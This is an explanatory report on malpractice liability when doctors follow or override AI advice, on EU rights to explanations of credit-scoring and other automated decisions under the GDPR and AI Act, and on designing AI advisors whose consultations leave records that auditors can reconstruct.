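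Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The physician either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

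In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with adults in the United States and Germany and with German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case.

| Participants | Followed AI, standard dose | Followed AI, nonstandard dose | Overrode AI, standard dose | Overrode AI, nonstandard dose |
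|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| US adults, repeat | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

In 2020, American participants rated a physician who had followed the AI 1.22 points higher than one who had given the same dose but overridden the AI, whichever dose it was. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points. Participants cared more about whether the physician had followed the AI than about whether the treatment was customary.

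In the American repeat, following the AI added 0.42 points and the standard dose added 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly emphasise that the pattern had lasted, but the effect of following the AI was only about a third as large as in 2020. The sample and the wording of the question had changed, so the smaller effect does not prove that Americans have become less impressed by AI, but it does make the 2020 figures a poor guide to the size of the effect.

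Both experiments contradict the legal scholars' prediction. In 2020, Americans rated physicians lower if they refused a nonstandard recommendation and gave the usual dose than if they accepted it. In the repeat, the difference was too small to detect.

In both the chemotherapy and radiology experiments, people were harder on doctors who overrode the AI than on doctors who followed it. This makes the results easier to reconcile, even though AI advice seems to protect the cancer doctor but endanger the radiologist. The chemotherapy experiments had no group without AI, so they can't show whether following the advice reduced blame or overriding it added some. The first radiology experiment did have such a group, and in the bleed case most of the difference was blame added by overriding the AI.

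### The price of an override

A radiologist who doubts a flag therefore takes a greater legal risk by overriding it than by accepting it. If they override it and the AI was right, about three-quarters of potential jurors may side with the patient, but if they accept it and the AI was wrong, the patient has another test and probably nobody sues. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients then go through anxiety, discomfort and further tests, and everyone pays more for healthcare.

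Defensive medicine means ordering tests or treatments mainly to avoid a lawsuit. In the table of 1,000 scans, a radiologist who accepted every AI flag would send 45 patients without a bleed for further checks. For a stroke patient, the result could be worse than an unnecessary test, because a false alarm about bleeding might delay or prevent treatment with t-PA.

In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both chemotherapy experiments, advises doctors to accept a standard recommendation from an AI unless they have a strong intuition that it is wrong. If the recommendation is nonstandard, he says they should use their best judgement but accept it when in doubt. He adds that a doctor who strongly believes the AI is wrong should still override it, since that could prevent harm.

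The last point matters because a doctor's legal risk depends on both the patient's chance of harm and how jurors judge the doctor afterwards. Suppose that every injured patient sues, and that doctors lose 50% of cases in which they followed the AI and 73% of those in which they overrode it. If following the AI carries a 4% chance of harm, the doctor has a 2% chance of losing a lawsuit. If overriding would cut the chance of harm to 2%, the doctor's risk falls to about 1.5%, and the override is better for both doctor and patient. But if overriding would cut the chance of harm only to 3%, the doctor's risk rises to about 2.2%, so following the AI is legally safer for the doctor even though overriding it is better for the patient.

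*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also reports that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. Years later, a patient's lawyer could find a flag there but no record of why the radiologist dismissed it.

It might help if the radiologist wrote down a short reason at the time, such as "Flagged area is an old calcification, unchanged since last year's scan." The note would show that the radiologist had looked at the flagged area, which a first reading can't show. It would take less time than a second full reading, and a medical expert could check it against the images. The two radiology experiments compared error rates and the order of reading, so we don't yet know whether jurors would give such a note any credit.

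### From a vignette to a verdict

All of these experiments used vignettes, short written cases in which the researchers control every detail. That control lets them attribute a difference in answers to the AI, but vignettes leave out most of a trial. Real jurors hear medical experts for both sides, who might disagree about whether the bleed was visible or whether a competent radiologist would have trusted the flag. An expert could also make the AI's error rates clearer or more confusing.

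The participants also never discussed the case, whereas real jurors have to reach a verdict together. If juries of twelve were drawn at random from the participants who judged the single reading, about 94% would start with at least seven members on the patient's side. For the double reading, the figure would be about 47%. If the initial majority usually prevailed, the gap between verdicts would be about twice as wide as the 22-point gap between individuals. Discussion could also narrow the gap, for example if a juror pointed out that both radiologists had dismissed the same correct warning.

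Few malpractice claims reach a jury, since most settle. The experiments are still relevant to settlements because, as Tobia and colleagues point out, both sides negotiate with the likely verdict in mind. But in every vignette the patient had already been harmed, so the experiments can't show whether using AI makes a doctor more or less likely to face a claim. They also cover only a brain bleed, a lung cancer and a dose of chemotherapy, and jurors might react differently to a family doctor who ignored a chatbot.

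### Doctor, hospital and vendor

American malpractice law is mostly state law, and it focuses on the doctor. The patient has to prove negligence, and much depends on how courts define a breach of the duty of care. Courts traditionally compared the doctor's conduct with custom, meaning what other doctors normally do, but some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. AI could affect either standard. Once most radiologists use a tool, ignoring it may look like a departure from custom. Tobia and colleagues expect the legal incentive to accept AI advice to grow as the use of AI becomes more common.

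A hospital can be vicariously liable for the mistakes of doctors it employs, but many American doctors work in hospitals as contractors, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable. The hospital may also be liable for its own negligence, for instance if it installs a tool without checking that it works or tells staff to use it for the wrong purpose.

Claims against the vendor, which is usually the provider, are harder to win. The patient might argue that the software was defective or its warnings inadequate, but would then have to show that the defect caused the injury. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that this is difficult when nobody can explain how the system reached its output. The vendor can also reply that the doctor made the decision. In an Alabama case about a death after heart screening, the software developer escaped liability because its licence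 left final medical decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

Under a licence of that kind, the vendor can defend itself by citing the doctor's authority to override the AI, even if the doctor lacked the time or information to override it. A contract may also include an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. If a hospital or medical practice has made that promise to the vendor, a patient could win against the vendor and the hospital or practice could still have to pay.

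### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, wants to change this arrangement. On 29 October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The AMA says doctors should not have to protect patients from faulty clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is beyond their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

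In November, the AMA went further and called for new federal and state laws. Bettelheim reports its main demands:

- Physicians should have protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors should be responsible for harmful errors that result when they require the use of a particular AI product.

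This is a change from the AMA's earlier position, quoted by Medical Economics, that physicians' liability for using AI should be limited and follow "current legal approaches to medical liability".

The case for the proposals is strongest when the doctor could not have detected the problem. The AMA gives the example of an AI making a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. If the doctor can't see which data the system used, holding the doctor liable does little to prevent the next error, while the vendor or the hospital could fix the data. Disclosure would also help doctors at trial, because jurors in Bernstein's first experiment who knew the AI's error rates judged radiologists less harshly.

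Hospitals support part of this. They generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform, since hospitals have difficulty finding flaws in an opaque system. But the AMA also wants to hold hospitals responsible for tools they require doctors to use. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has urged the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

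There is also a case against the shield. In June 2026, the AMA adopted policies requiring AI to remain an assistive tool under physicians' oversight. If physicians insist on the final say, patients can reasonably expect them to answer for how they use it. A doctor who can't be sued for following bad advice also has less reason to check it. And a patient who can't sue the doctor may be left with only a claim against a vendor with a licence like the one in Alabama. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms in society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are increasingly holding AI companies responsible for what their systems do. If he is right, patients are less likely to go without compensation, but doctors also have less need of a shield.

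The shield could also make the bind worse. It would protect a doctor who followed wrong advice, because the AI product then contributed to the injury. It would probably not protect the radiologist in the mock trials, who overrode a correct flag, because the AI did not injure that patient. Jurors already judge doctors who override the AI more harshly than doctors who follow it, and the shield would widen that gap. A legislature could reduce this effect by also protecting reasonable overrides, such as those where the doctor recorded a specific medical reason at the time. Courts would then have to examine whether the doctor used the advice carefully, not whether they agreed with it.

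## SCHUFA and the European right to an explanation

A patient who sues over a missed bleed may learn during the lawsuit what the AI flagged and why the radiologist dismissed it. In the European Union, some people can demand an explanation without suing for damages. The leading cases are about credit scores. A credit agency sends a lender a score, the lender refuses a loan, and the applicant asks why. The agency replies that it did not refuse the loan, and the lender does not know how the agency calculated the score.

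### How a human takes a decision outside Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits some automated decisions. It applies when three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

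An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then generally ask for a human to intervene, and can contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The word "solely" usually excludes hybrid decisions from Article 22. If a loan officer reads the application, considers the score and decides, the decision rests partly on human judgment, so the second condition is not met. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. British law now has a similar test.

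An applicant refused by a computer can demand information about how it works, but may have no such right if an officer seriously considered the same score before refusing. This gives a lender that would rather not explain its scores a reason to add an officer to the process, and the applicant can't easily tell whether the officer seriously considered the score.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder to avoid Article 22 in this way. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to remove entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld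 the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The Court went through the three conditions in turn:

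1. "Decision" is a broad term, and it can include the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA calculates the score automatically, so the decision rests solely on automated processing.
3. The score affects the applicant significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

The Court concluded that a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Because the Court treated the score as the decision, the second condition now tests whether a human helped to calculate the score, rather than whether one helped to decide on the loan. A loan officer's involvement therefore no longer takes the score outside Article 22. What the officer does with the score still matters, but only under the third condition.

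SCHUFA had a reasonable objection, since the lender, not the agency, refuses the loan. The Court's main reply was that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from the agency, and the lender generally would not have the information to give one. In Loomis, Chief Justice Roggensack distinguished between considering a score and relying on it, but this had little effect on what a defendant could find out. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a similar distinction determines whether the agency has to explain the score at all.

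### Reliance as a fact to be proved

The Court accepted the Wiesbaden court's account of how much banks rely on SCHUFA rather than making its own finding, and left other national courts to establish the facts in their own cases. It did not specify how to measure reliance.

Suppose two banks each receive 100 applications from people with low scores, and each refuses 97. Without the scores, the first bank would have refused 60 of these applicants because of their income or debts, so the scores account for 37 refusals. The second bank checks income more strictly and would have refused 95 anyway, so the scores account for two. Both banks refuse people with low scores "in almost all cases", but only the first relies heavily on the scores, in the sense that they change many of its decisions. The finding from Wiesbaden, like the 95% figure for VioGén, is a rate of agreement and doesn't show how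 often the advice changed the decision.

German courts have disagreed about what an applicant must prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a review of the case law about two years after the judgment, describes the split:

| Court | Date | What it accepted or required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court | May 2024 | An abstract risk that the score would be decisive | Banned the automated calculation and forwarding of scores |
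| Munich Higher Regional Court | February 2025 | Specific proof for the individual decision | Rejected the claim |
| Bamberg Regional Court | March 2025 | Commercial use of the score, plus letters from banks | Banned fully automated scoring of the claimant, awarded €1,000 |
| Bayreuth Regional Court | April 2025 | A presumption of influence, which SCHUFA could rebut | Awarded €3,000 for several violations |
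| Nuremberg Higher Regional Court | June 2025 | Specific proof for the individual decision | Rejected the claim |

The Bayreuth court presumed that SCHUFA's scores influence decisions because SCHUFA is central to the credit market and businesses pay for its scores. In the court's view, a bad score nearly always leads to a refusal in automated mass business, although other factors may count in larger loans. The claimant had also shown specific refusals, some of which mentioned the score, and SCHUFA failed to rebut the presumption. The refusals were better evidence of influence than the payments. Paying for a score suggests that it is useful, but a bank might use it mainly to confirm its own view.

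The higher courts pointed out that the Court of Justice had not created a general presumption. They also relied on German rules that require lenders to consider income, assets and other factors. Those rules are weak evidence of how lenders behave, because a bank can consider an applicant's income, as the law requires, and still let the score determine its decision. PayTechLaw adds that it is disputed how much weight lenders must give these other factors, particularly for very small loans and "buy now, pay later" purchases.

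The disagreement may come partly from using one standard of proof for two different claims. An applicant who wants SCHUFA to explain a score needs to show that such scores matter to lenders, and a lender's general practice is good evidence of that. But an applicant who wants compensation for a lost loan is making a claim about one decision, so it is fairer to ask for evidence about that decision.

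SCHUFA announced it would appeal the three rulings against it. When PayTechLaw wrote its review, the Wiesbaden court had not yet given its final judgment in OQ's case. German legislators were also working on a specific legal basis for credit scoring, which could make the dispute less important if it satisfies EU law.

### Who holds the proof

The lender holds most of the evidence about the individual decision. The applicant has a refusal letter and SCHUFA has the score and the formula, but only the lender has the cutoff it used, its instructions to staff and any notes by the officer. Applicants had sued only SCHUFA, so the rule in Munich and Nuremberg requires them to prove what happened at the lender, which is not a party to the lawsuit.

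The Bayreuth presumption shifts this problem to SCHUFA, which does not have the lender's file either. But SCHUFA is in a better position to get the evidence, because it has contracts with lenders and could require them to report how they use its scores. A court could also seek the evidence from the lender, since German civil procedure allows judges to order third parties to produce documents that one side has referred to.

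If a lender opened its records, the method that Angelova and colleagues used to study bail decisions could supply much of the missing evidence. If the lender approves 80% of applicants just above its cutoff and 10% of those just below, the score probably changes most of the decisions near the cutoff. That would be strong evidence of the lender's general practice, but not of why it refused any particular applicant.

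Lenders have mixed reasons to keep good records. PayTechLaw advises them to document how much weight they give the score compared with other criteria. A lender that wants to stay outside Article 22 should be able to show that it assessed the whole application and that the score played only a supporting role. This advice is legally sensible, but it means some lenders will write their files to show that the score was not decisive. A note that "all circumstances were considered" would do little to help a court determine what the officer would have done without the score.

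### A rejection within about a minute

Reliance is much easier to prove when no human takes part. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority decided a case that began with complaints organised by the campaign group noyb. According to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, a consumer applied online for a contract with an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the application, then rejected it within about a minute, using a score from the credit agency KSV1870.

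The authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement in the rejection. The short time was a good clue, but the steps in the supplier's workflow were better evidence. If software rejects everyone below a certain score, an investigator can read that rule and work out what a higher score would have changed, but there is no such rule to read when an officer thinks for ten minutes before refusing.

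The authority found that both companies had made automated decisions that led to the rejection. The supplier could rely on the exception for contracts, although it had told the applicant too little. KSV1870 acted unlawfully because it had no contract with the applicant, no legal authorisation and no consent. The authority therefore barred it from calculating scores about the applicant for automated decisions unless the applicant agrees.

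Later that month, the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company had rejected credit card applications without human intervention and sent boilerplate replies to requests for an explanation.

### Explaining the score

In February 2025, the Court of Justice addressed what "meaningful information" about a score means when the score counts as an automated decision (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak.

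The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. The American judges who saw such explanations for their risk tool had little use for them. A customer has more reason to care, because they may be able to correct a wrong entry or pay off a debt.

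Dun & Bradstreet could not withhold the information simply by calling it a trade secret. The Court required a company that makes this argument to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Eric Loomis had no comparable procedure for the COMPAS formula.

This right entitles people to an explanation of the system. The explanation could show that two missed payments lowered a score from 60 to 45, but not whether the lender would have approved the loan at a score of 60, or whether the loan officer had already decided to refuse because of the applicant's income.

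### Article 86 and the role of the AI system

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is closer to a right to an explanation of the decision. A person can ask the deployer to explain the decision's main elements and "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

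Unlike Article 22, this right covers many hybrid decisions, because it applies to a decision taken "on the basis of" an AI system's output, whether or not a human also took part. It applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it mostly covers decisions that the GDPR leaves out because they aren't based "solely" on automated processing.

Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. The annex includes credit scoring, recruitment and some police work. Someone refused a €500 loan could therefore have a right to an explanation under Article 86, but the patient with the missed blood clot probably would not, because diagnostic software is usually classed as high-risk under a different annex, as a medical device.

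The phrase about the AI system's role has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a bank need only describe its usual procedure, for example that officers see a score and may depart from it. On the strong reading, it must explain how the score affected the decision in this case. The article's title refers to "individual decision-making" and the person can ask about the decision actually taken, which favours the strong reading. However, a bank can explain the score's effect only if it knows what that effect was.

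### A sample answer for a refused loan

Suppose a loan officer refuses an application for €12,000, and the applicant asks the bank for an explanation under Article 86. A full answer might contain the sentences below. An asterisk marks what the bank could not learn from an ordinary file, which contains only the application, the score and the refusal.

| Sentence in the bank's answer | Where the bank would find it |
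|---|---|
| "Our credit-scoring system estimated a 14% chance that you would fall behind on repayments." | The stored score |
| "Above 10%, our guidelines advise officers to refuse, but officers may still approve the loan." | The bank's written policy |
| "The repayments would have taken 38% of your income." | The application |
| "The officer read your letter about the payment you missed in 2024."* | A note from the time, or a log of opened documents |
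| "Before seeing the score, the officer intended to approve the loan."* | A provisional decision entered before the score appeared |
| "The officer refused because of the score."* | Both decisions and a reason for the change |
| "Your income alone would not have led us to refuse."* | The provisional decision, with the officer's reasons |
| "Without the missed payment, the estimate would have been 9%."* | A rerun of the same version of the system on the same data |

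Without the records, the bank could still send the first three sentences. All three are true, and an applicant might well accept them as a complete explanation. But they give two grounds for refusal without showing whether either one changed the decision.

An honest bank would add that it doesn't know whether the score made a difference. Article 86 does not itself require the bank to keep records that would let it find out. The last sentence in the table poses a different problem, because the bank may need the provider's help to rerun the system.

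### Logs and human oversight

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, though separate rules apply to banks and other financial institutions.

These logs mainly record what the machine did. For a credit score, the Act does not require a log of what the officer thought before seeing the score, or of why the officer followed it. For systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images, the logs must also identify the people who verified the result, and in most cases at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These people know which match the system proposed, so their confirmations are not unaided judgments.

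Six months is also short compared with the time a dispute can take. OQ complained to the Hesse commissioner in October 2018, and the Court of Justice gave its ruling more than five years later. If the lender had kept its logs only for the minimum period, it would have deleted them long before any court asked about them.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties may reduce overreliance, but they concern what an officer is able to do, so a bank could comply fully and still have no evidence of whether a particular officer used that ability.

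### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date, but 2 December 2027 for most high-risk duties for Annex III systems. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness assessment among the postponed uses.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amending regulation did not postpone it. The regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the duties on logging and oversight, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) likewise concludes that the amendment leaves the dates of other obligations unchanged. Article 86 therefore took effect sixteen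 months before the duties that would produce some of the records needed to answer a request.

A refused applicant probably can't enforce the right to an explanation yet, because of a transitional rule in Article 111 of the AI Act. For high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III starts to apply, the Act binds operators, including deployers such as banks, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. If the relevant date is 2 December 2027, private banks are exempt from the whole Act, apart from the prohibited practices, for every scoring system they use today. A bank that never significantly changes its system's design could remain exempt after 2027. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems stay the same.

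A court could read the exemption more narrowly. Chapter III has no single start date, because one of its sections has applied since August 2025. According to the regulation's preamble, the grace period is also largely meant to spare providers from having existing products certified again, and a bank can explain a refused loan without a new certificate. But the rule exempts operators from "this Regulation" rather than from particular chapters, so the bank has the better argument. The bank could add that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also postponed, which makes it uncertain whether any system yet counts as high-risk for Article 86.

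Somebody refused a consumer loan now has a more promising route to an explanation. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers credit assessments that involve automated processing, even if a human makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a review and for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated processing and how it affected the decision. This right to an explanation is close to the strong reading of Article 86, and a lender would need the same records to answer well.

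### Questions that a process cannot answer

Better logs would not always help, because some questions concern information that never existed. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, develop a way to find such questions before an organisation starts using an AI system. They define transparency as a relation between a process and the questions that people in a particular role need answered. For example, a hiring process is transparent to rejected applicants if the information available to them answers their legitimate questions.

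The method has three main steps. The researchers first list the roles and the questions that people in each role have. They then map where the process produces information, how one piece of information leads to another, and who can see each piece. Finally, they check whether the available information rules out all but one answer to each question. If two different answers fit the same information, the question stays open, however well the explanation is worded.

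Brännström and colleagues tried this at a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. In the existing process, a recruiter and a hiring manager each scored applicants' CVs independently on a four-grade scale, then met to agree on a shortlist. Nobody formally recorded the reasons for the choice. The AI tool would interview applicants by chat, score their answers and rank them. In one version of the plan, its ranking would replace the two human scores, but the recruiter and manager would still meet to agree on the shortlist.

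| Question | Existing process | AI ranking replaces human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Answerable | Partly |
| Human resources manager: how was this decision reached, according to the logs? | Not answerable | Partly |
| Appeals assessor: what was the decision based on? | Answerable with help from others | Partly |
| Appeals assessor: would other facts have changed the decision, according to the logs? | Partly | Not answerable |

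The AI tool would improve the answer to the human resources manager's question because software stores its scores, whereas the meetings had left little more than personal notes. But it would also remove the independent scores, because people would arrive at the meeting with the AI's ranking and no opinion of their own. An assessor could not later find out whether the meeting would have chosen the same people without the ranking, even from a complete recording, because nobody had judged the applicants without it. The same is true of the loan officer who opens the application and the score together.

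A third version of the plan would have dropped the meeting and excluded everyone below a certain rank. No human would have assessed the excluded applicants, so the AI's role would be easier to explain. As in the Austrian energy case, less human involvement would make the decision easier to reconstruct, but hardly fairer to the applicant.

The researchers also found that outsourced human evaluators produced the tool's scores for a minority of applicants, but recruiters couldn't see which ones. A recruiter who told an applicant "the AI gave you a low score" might therefore have been wrong. After the assessment, the municipality introduced logging for its informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which applicants humans had scored.

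The ratings in the table are the researchers' own judgments about a single case, and Brännström co-owns the firm that carried out the assessment. The method also assumes the records are true, but a loan officer could write down a provisional decision they never held.

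## The proposal to train AI advisors for later reconstruction

A bank or hospital that finds gaps in its records can change its forms and logs. It could also change the AI advisor. One proposal is to train advisors so that an ordinary consultation leaves behind what an auditor would need for reconstruction. Such an advisor would:

1. ask for the decision-maker's own view before giving advice;
2. give its recommendation as separate claims, each with evidence and a level of confidence;
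3. list what would change the recommendation;
4. ask which claims the decision-maker adopted.

No study has tested the whole proposal, but researchers have tested several of its parts. Some of these seem to make advice more persuasive without making it easier to judge. Other parts need only a well-designed form, not training.

### A discharge recommendation in two forms

Suppose a 74-year-old man has spent four days in hospital with pneumonia, and a doctor has to decide whether he can go home today. An ordinary AI advisor might write:

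> The patient is suitable for discharge today. His infection is responding to antibiotics, his oxygen level is stable and he has support at home. Prescribe five more days of oral antibiotics and arrange a check-up within a week.

The doctor sends the patient home. An auditor who later opens the file can see that the AI advisor recommended discharge and that the doctor followed the recommendation, but can't tell whether the doctor would have kept the patient another night without the advice. If the doctor's note repeats the advisor's three reasons, the auditor can't tell whether the doctor checked them or just copied them.

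In the proposed form, the doctor first enters a view: "Keep until tomorrow. Worried about the low oxygen reading overnight." The advisor then recommends discharge, and the doctor responds to each of its claims.

| Advisor's claim | Evidence | Confidence | Doctor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The infection is clearing | Normal temperature for 36 hours, white cell count down from 16 to 9 | 95% | Already thought so |
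| A loose sensor caused the low oxygen reading | The reading returned to 95% when the nurse refitted the sensor | 85% | Adopted |
| The patient has help at home | The admission form lists a daughter | 60% | Rejected: she is abroad until Friday |

The advisor also states that it would reverse its recommendation if the patient's oxygen level fell below 92% while he walked, or if nobody could look in on him tonight. The doctor walks him down the corridor, and his oxygen stays at 94%. The doctor then books a nurse for the evening and discharges him.

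An auditor could infer from this record that the doctor switched from keeping the patient to discharging him after seeing the advice. The claim about the sensor is the most likely reason, because it addresses the one worry the doctor had written down beforehand. The claim about the infection probably didn't affect the decision. The claim about help at home was wrong, and the doctor noticed the error. If the patient returns two days later short of breath, the auditor would know to start with the nurse's note about the sensor.

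The inferences could still be mistaken. The doctor might have changed the decision after a second look at the chart, even without advice. "Adopted" is a self-report, and people often misjudge what influenced them. Still, a report about one claim, made a few minutes later, should be more accurate than a general recollection after a complaint. If the doctor had first written "discharge", the record would show that the advice did not change the decision, but not whether it made the doctor less careful.

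Recording claims separately matters because people can accept a recommendation and reject the reasons for it, or the reverse, and a single "accept" button would not record the difference. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues presented 121 people with everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. One AI advisor matched the participant's values in its decision, another in its reasons, and a third in both. When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants most often (40% of choices) picked the advisor that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite decision. The study did not measure whose advice they followed.

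### What needs training and what does not

A hospital could introduce much of the proposal with software and a few rules.

| Part of the proposal | What software or a rule can do | What training could add |
|---|---|---|
| First view | Hide the advice until the doctor has answered | A useful follow-up question when the answer is vague |
| Separate claims | Provide a template with links to the patient's file | Claims that reflect what the recommendation depends on |
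| Confidence | Compare past claims with what turned out to be true | Confidence that matches accuracy from the start |
| What would change the advice | Run the system again with one fact changed | Good predictions of which facts matter |
| Claims adopted | Show a list with boxes to tick | A list that covers influential remarks in a long conversation |

The software should also lock the AI's recommendation before showing the AI the doctor's view, so that the two stay independent. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) describes software that stores each request, the situation that led to it, the AI's response and the user's assessment as one record. The paper points out that an ordinary log is ambiguous even when it is empty, because a person who never consulted the AI may have been doing well alone or may have been stuck and not thought to ask.

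When a decision follows explicit criteria, software can work out much of the explanation. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that checks whether patients qualify for clinical trials. Language models turn the trial's rules and the patient's file into formal requirements and facts. The system then outputs the decision, the steps that led to it, the assumptions that fill gaps in the file, and the conditions that would reverse it. A discharge decision is harder to handle this way because no complete list of criteria exists, but a list of assumptions would still be useful. The advisor had assumed that the daughter was available, and the doctor could correct this only because the advisor had stated it.

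Software can also test what would change a recommendation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues investigated odd behaviour in language models by editing the prompt and sampling new responses. One model misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2. At that price, a hospital could investigate a disputed discharge, for example by deleting the nurse's note about the sensor and counting how often the advisor still recommends sending the patient home.

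When an advisor lists what would change its advice, it is predicting the results of such reruns, and it may be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a specific edit would change their behaviour, and the models improved even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker, mixed results. An auditor should therefore trust a rerun more than an advisor's description of its own behaviour.

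Training has a clearer role in making confidence match accuracy, which researchers call calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains one method, RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the advisor is right about 70% of claims of a certain kind. If it always gives a confidence of 100%, its average reward is 0.40. If it always gives 70%, the average is 0.49, and no other confidence gives a higher average. The penalty for misplaced confidence can never exceed 1. If it were unlimited, a model facing a difficult question could score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and also draws on confidence statements that the model makes while reasoning.

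Words are a poor substitute for these numbers, because readers interpret "probably" differently. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, treat such a phrase as the range of probabilities that different readers might take it to mean. They rewrite a model's finished answers to match the model's calibrated confidence, so even calibration does not always require retraining the advisor.

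### Why chatbots are different

A score appears once, so a form can record what the doctor thought before and after seeing it. A chatbot's advice is harder to record because it is spread over a conversation. Suppose the doctor asks whether the pneumonia patient is ready to go home, and the chatbot replies that the main issue is his oxygen level. The doctor spends ten minutes on oxygen and never asks who will be at home. The chatbot's choice of topic may have influenced the decision more than anything else in the conversation, but a form that lists recommendations would leave it out because it was not a recommendation.

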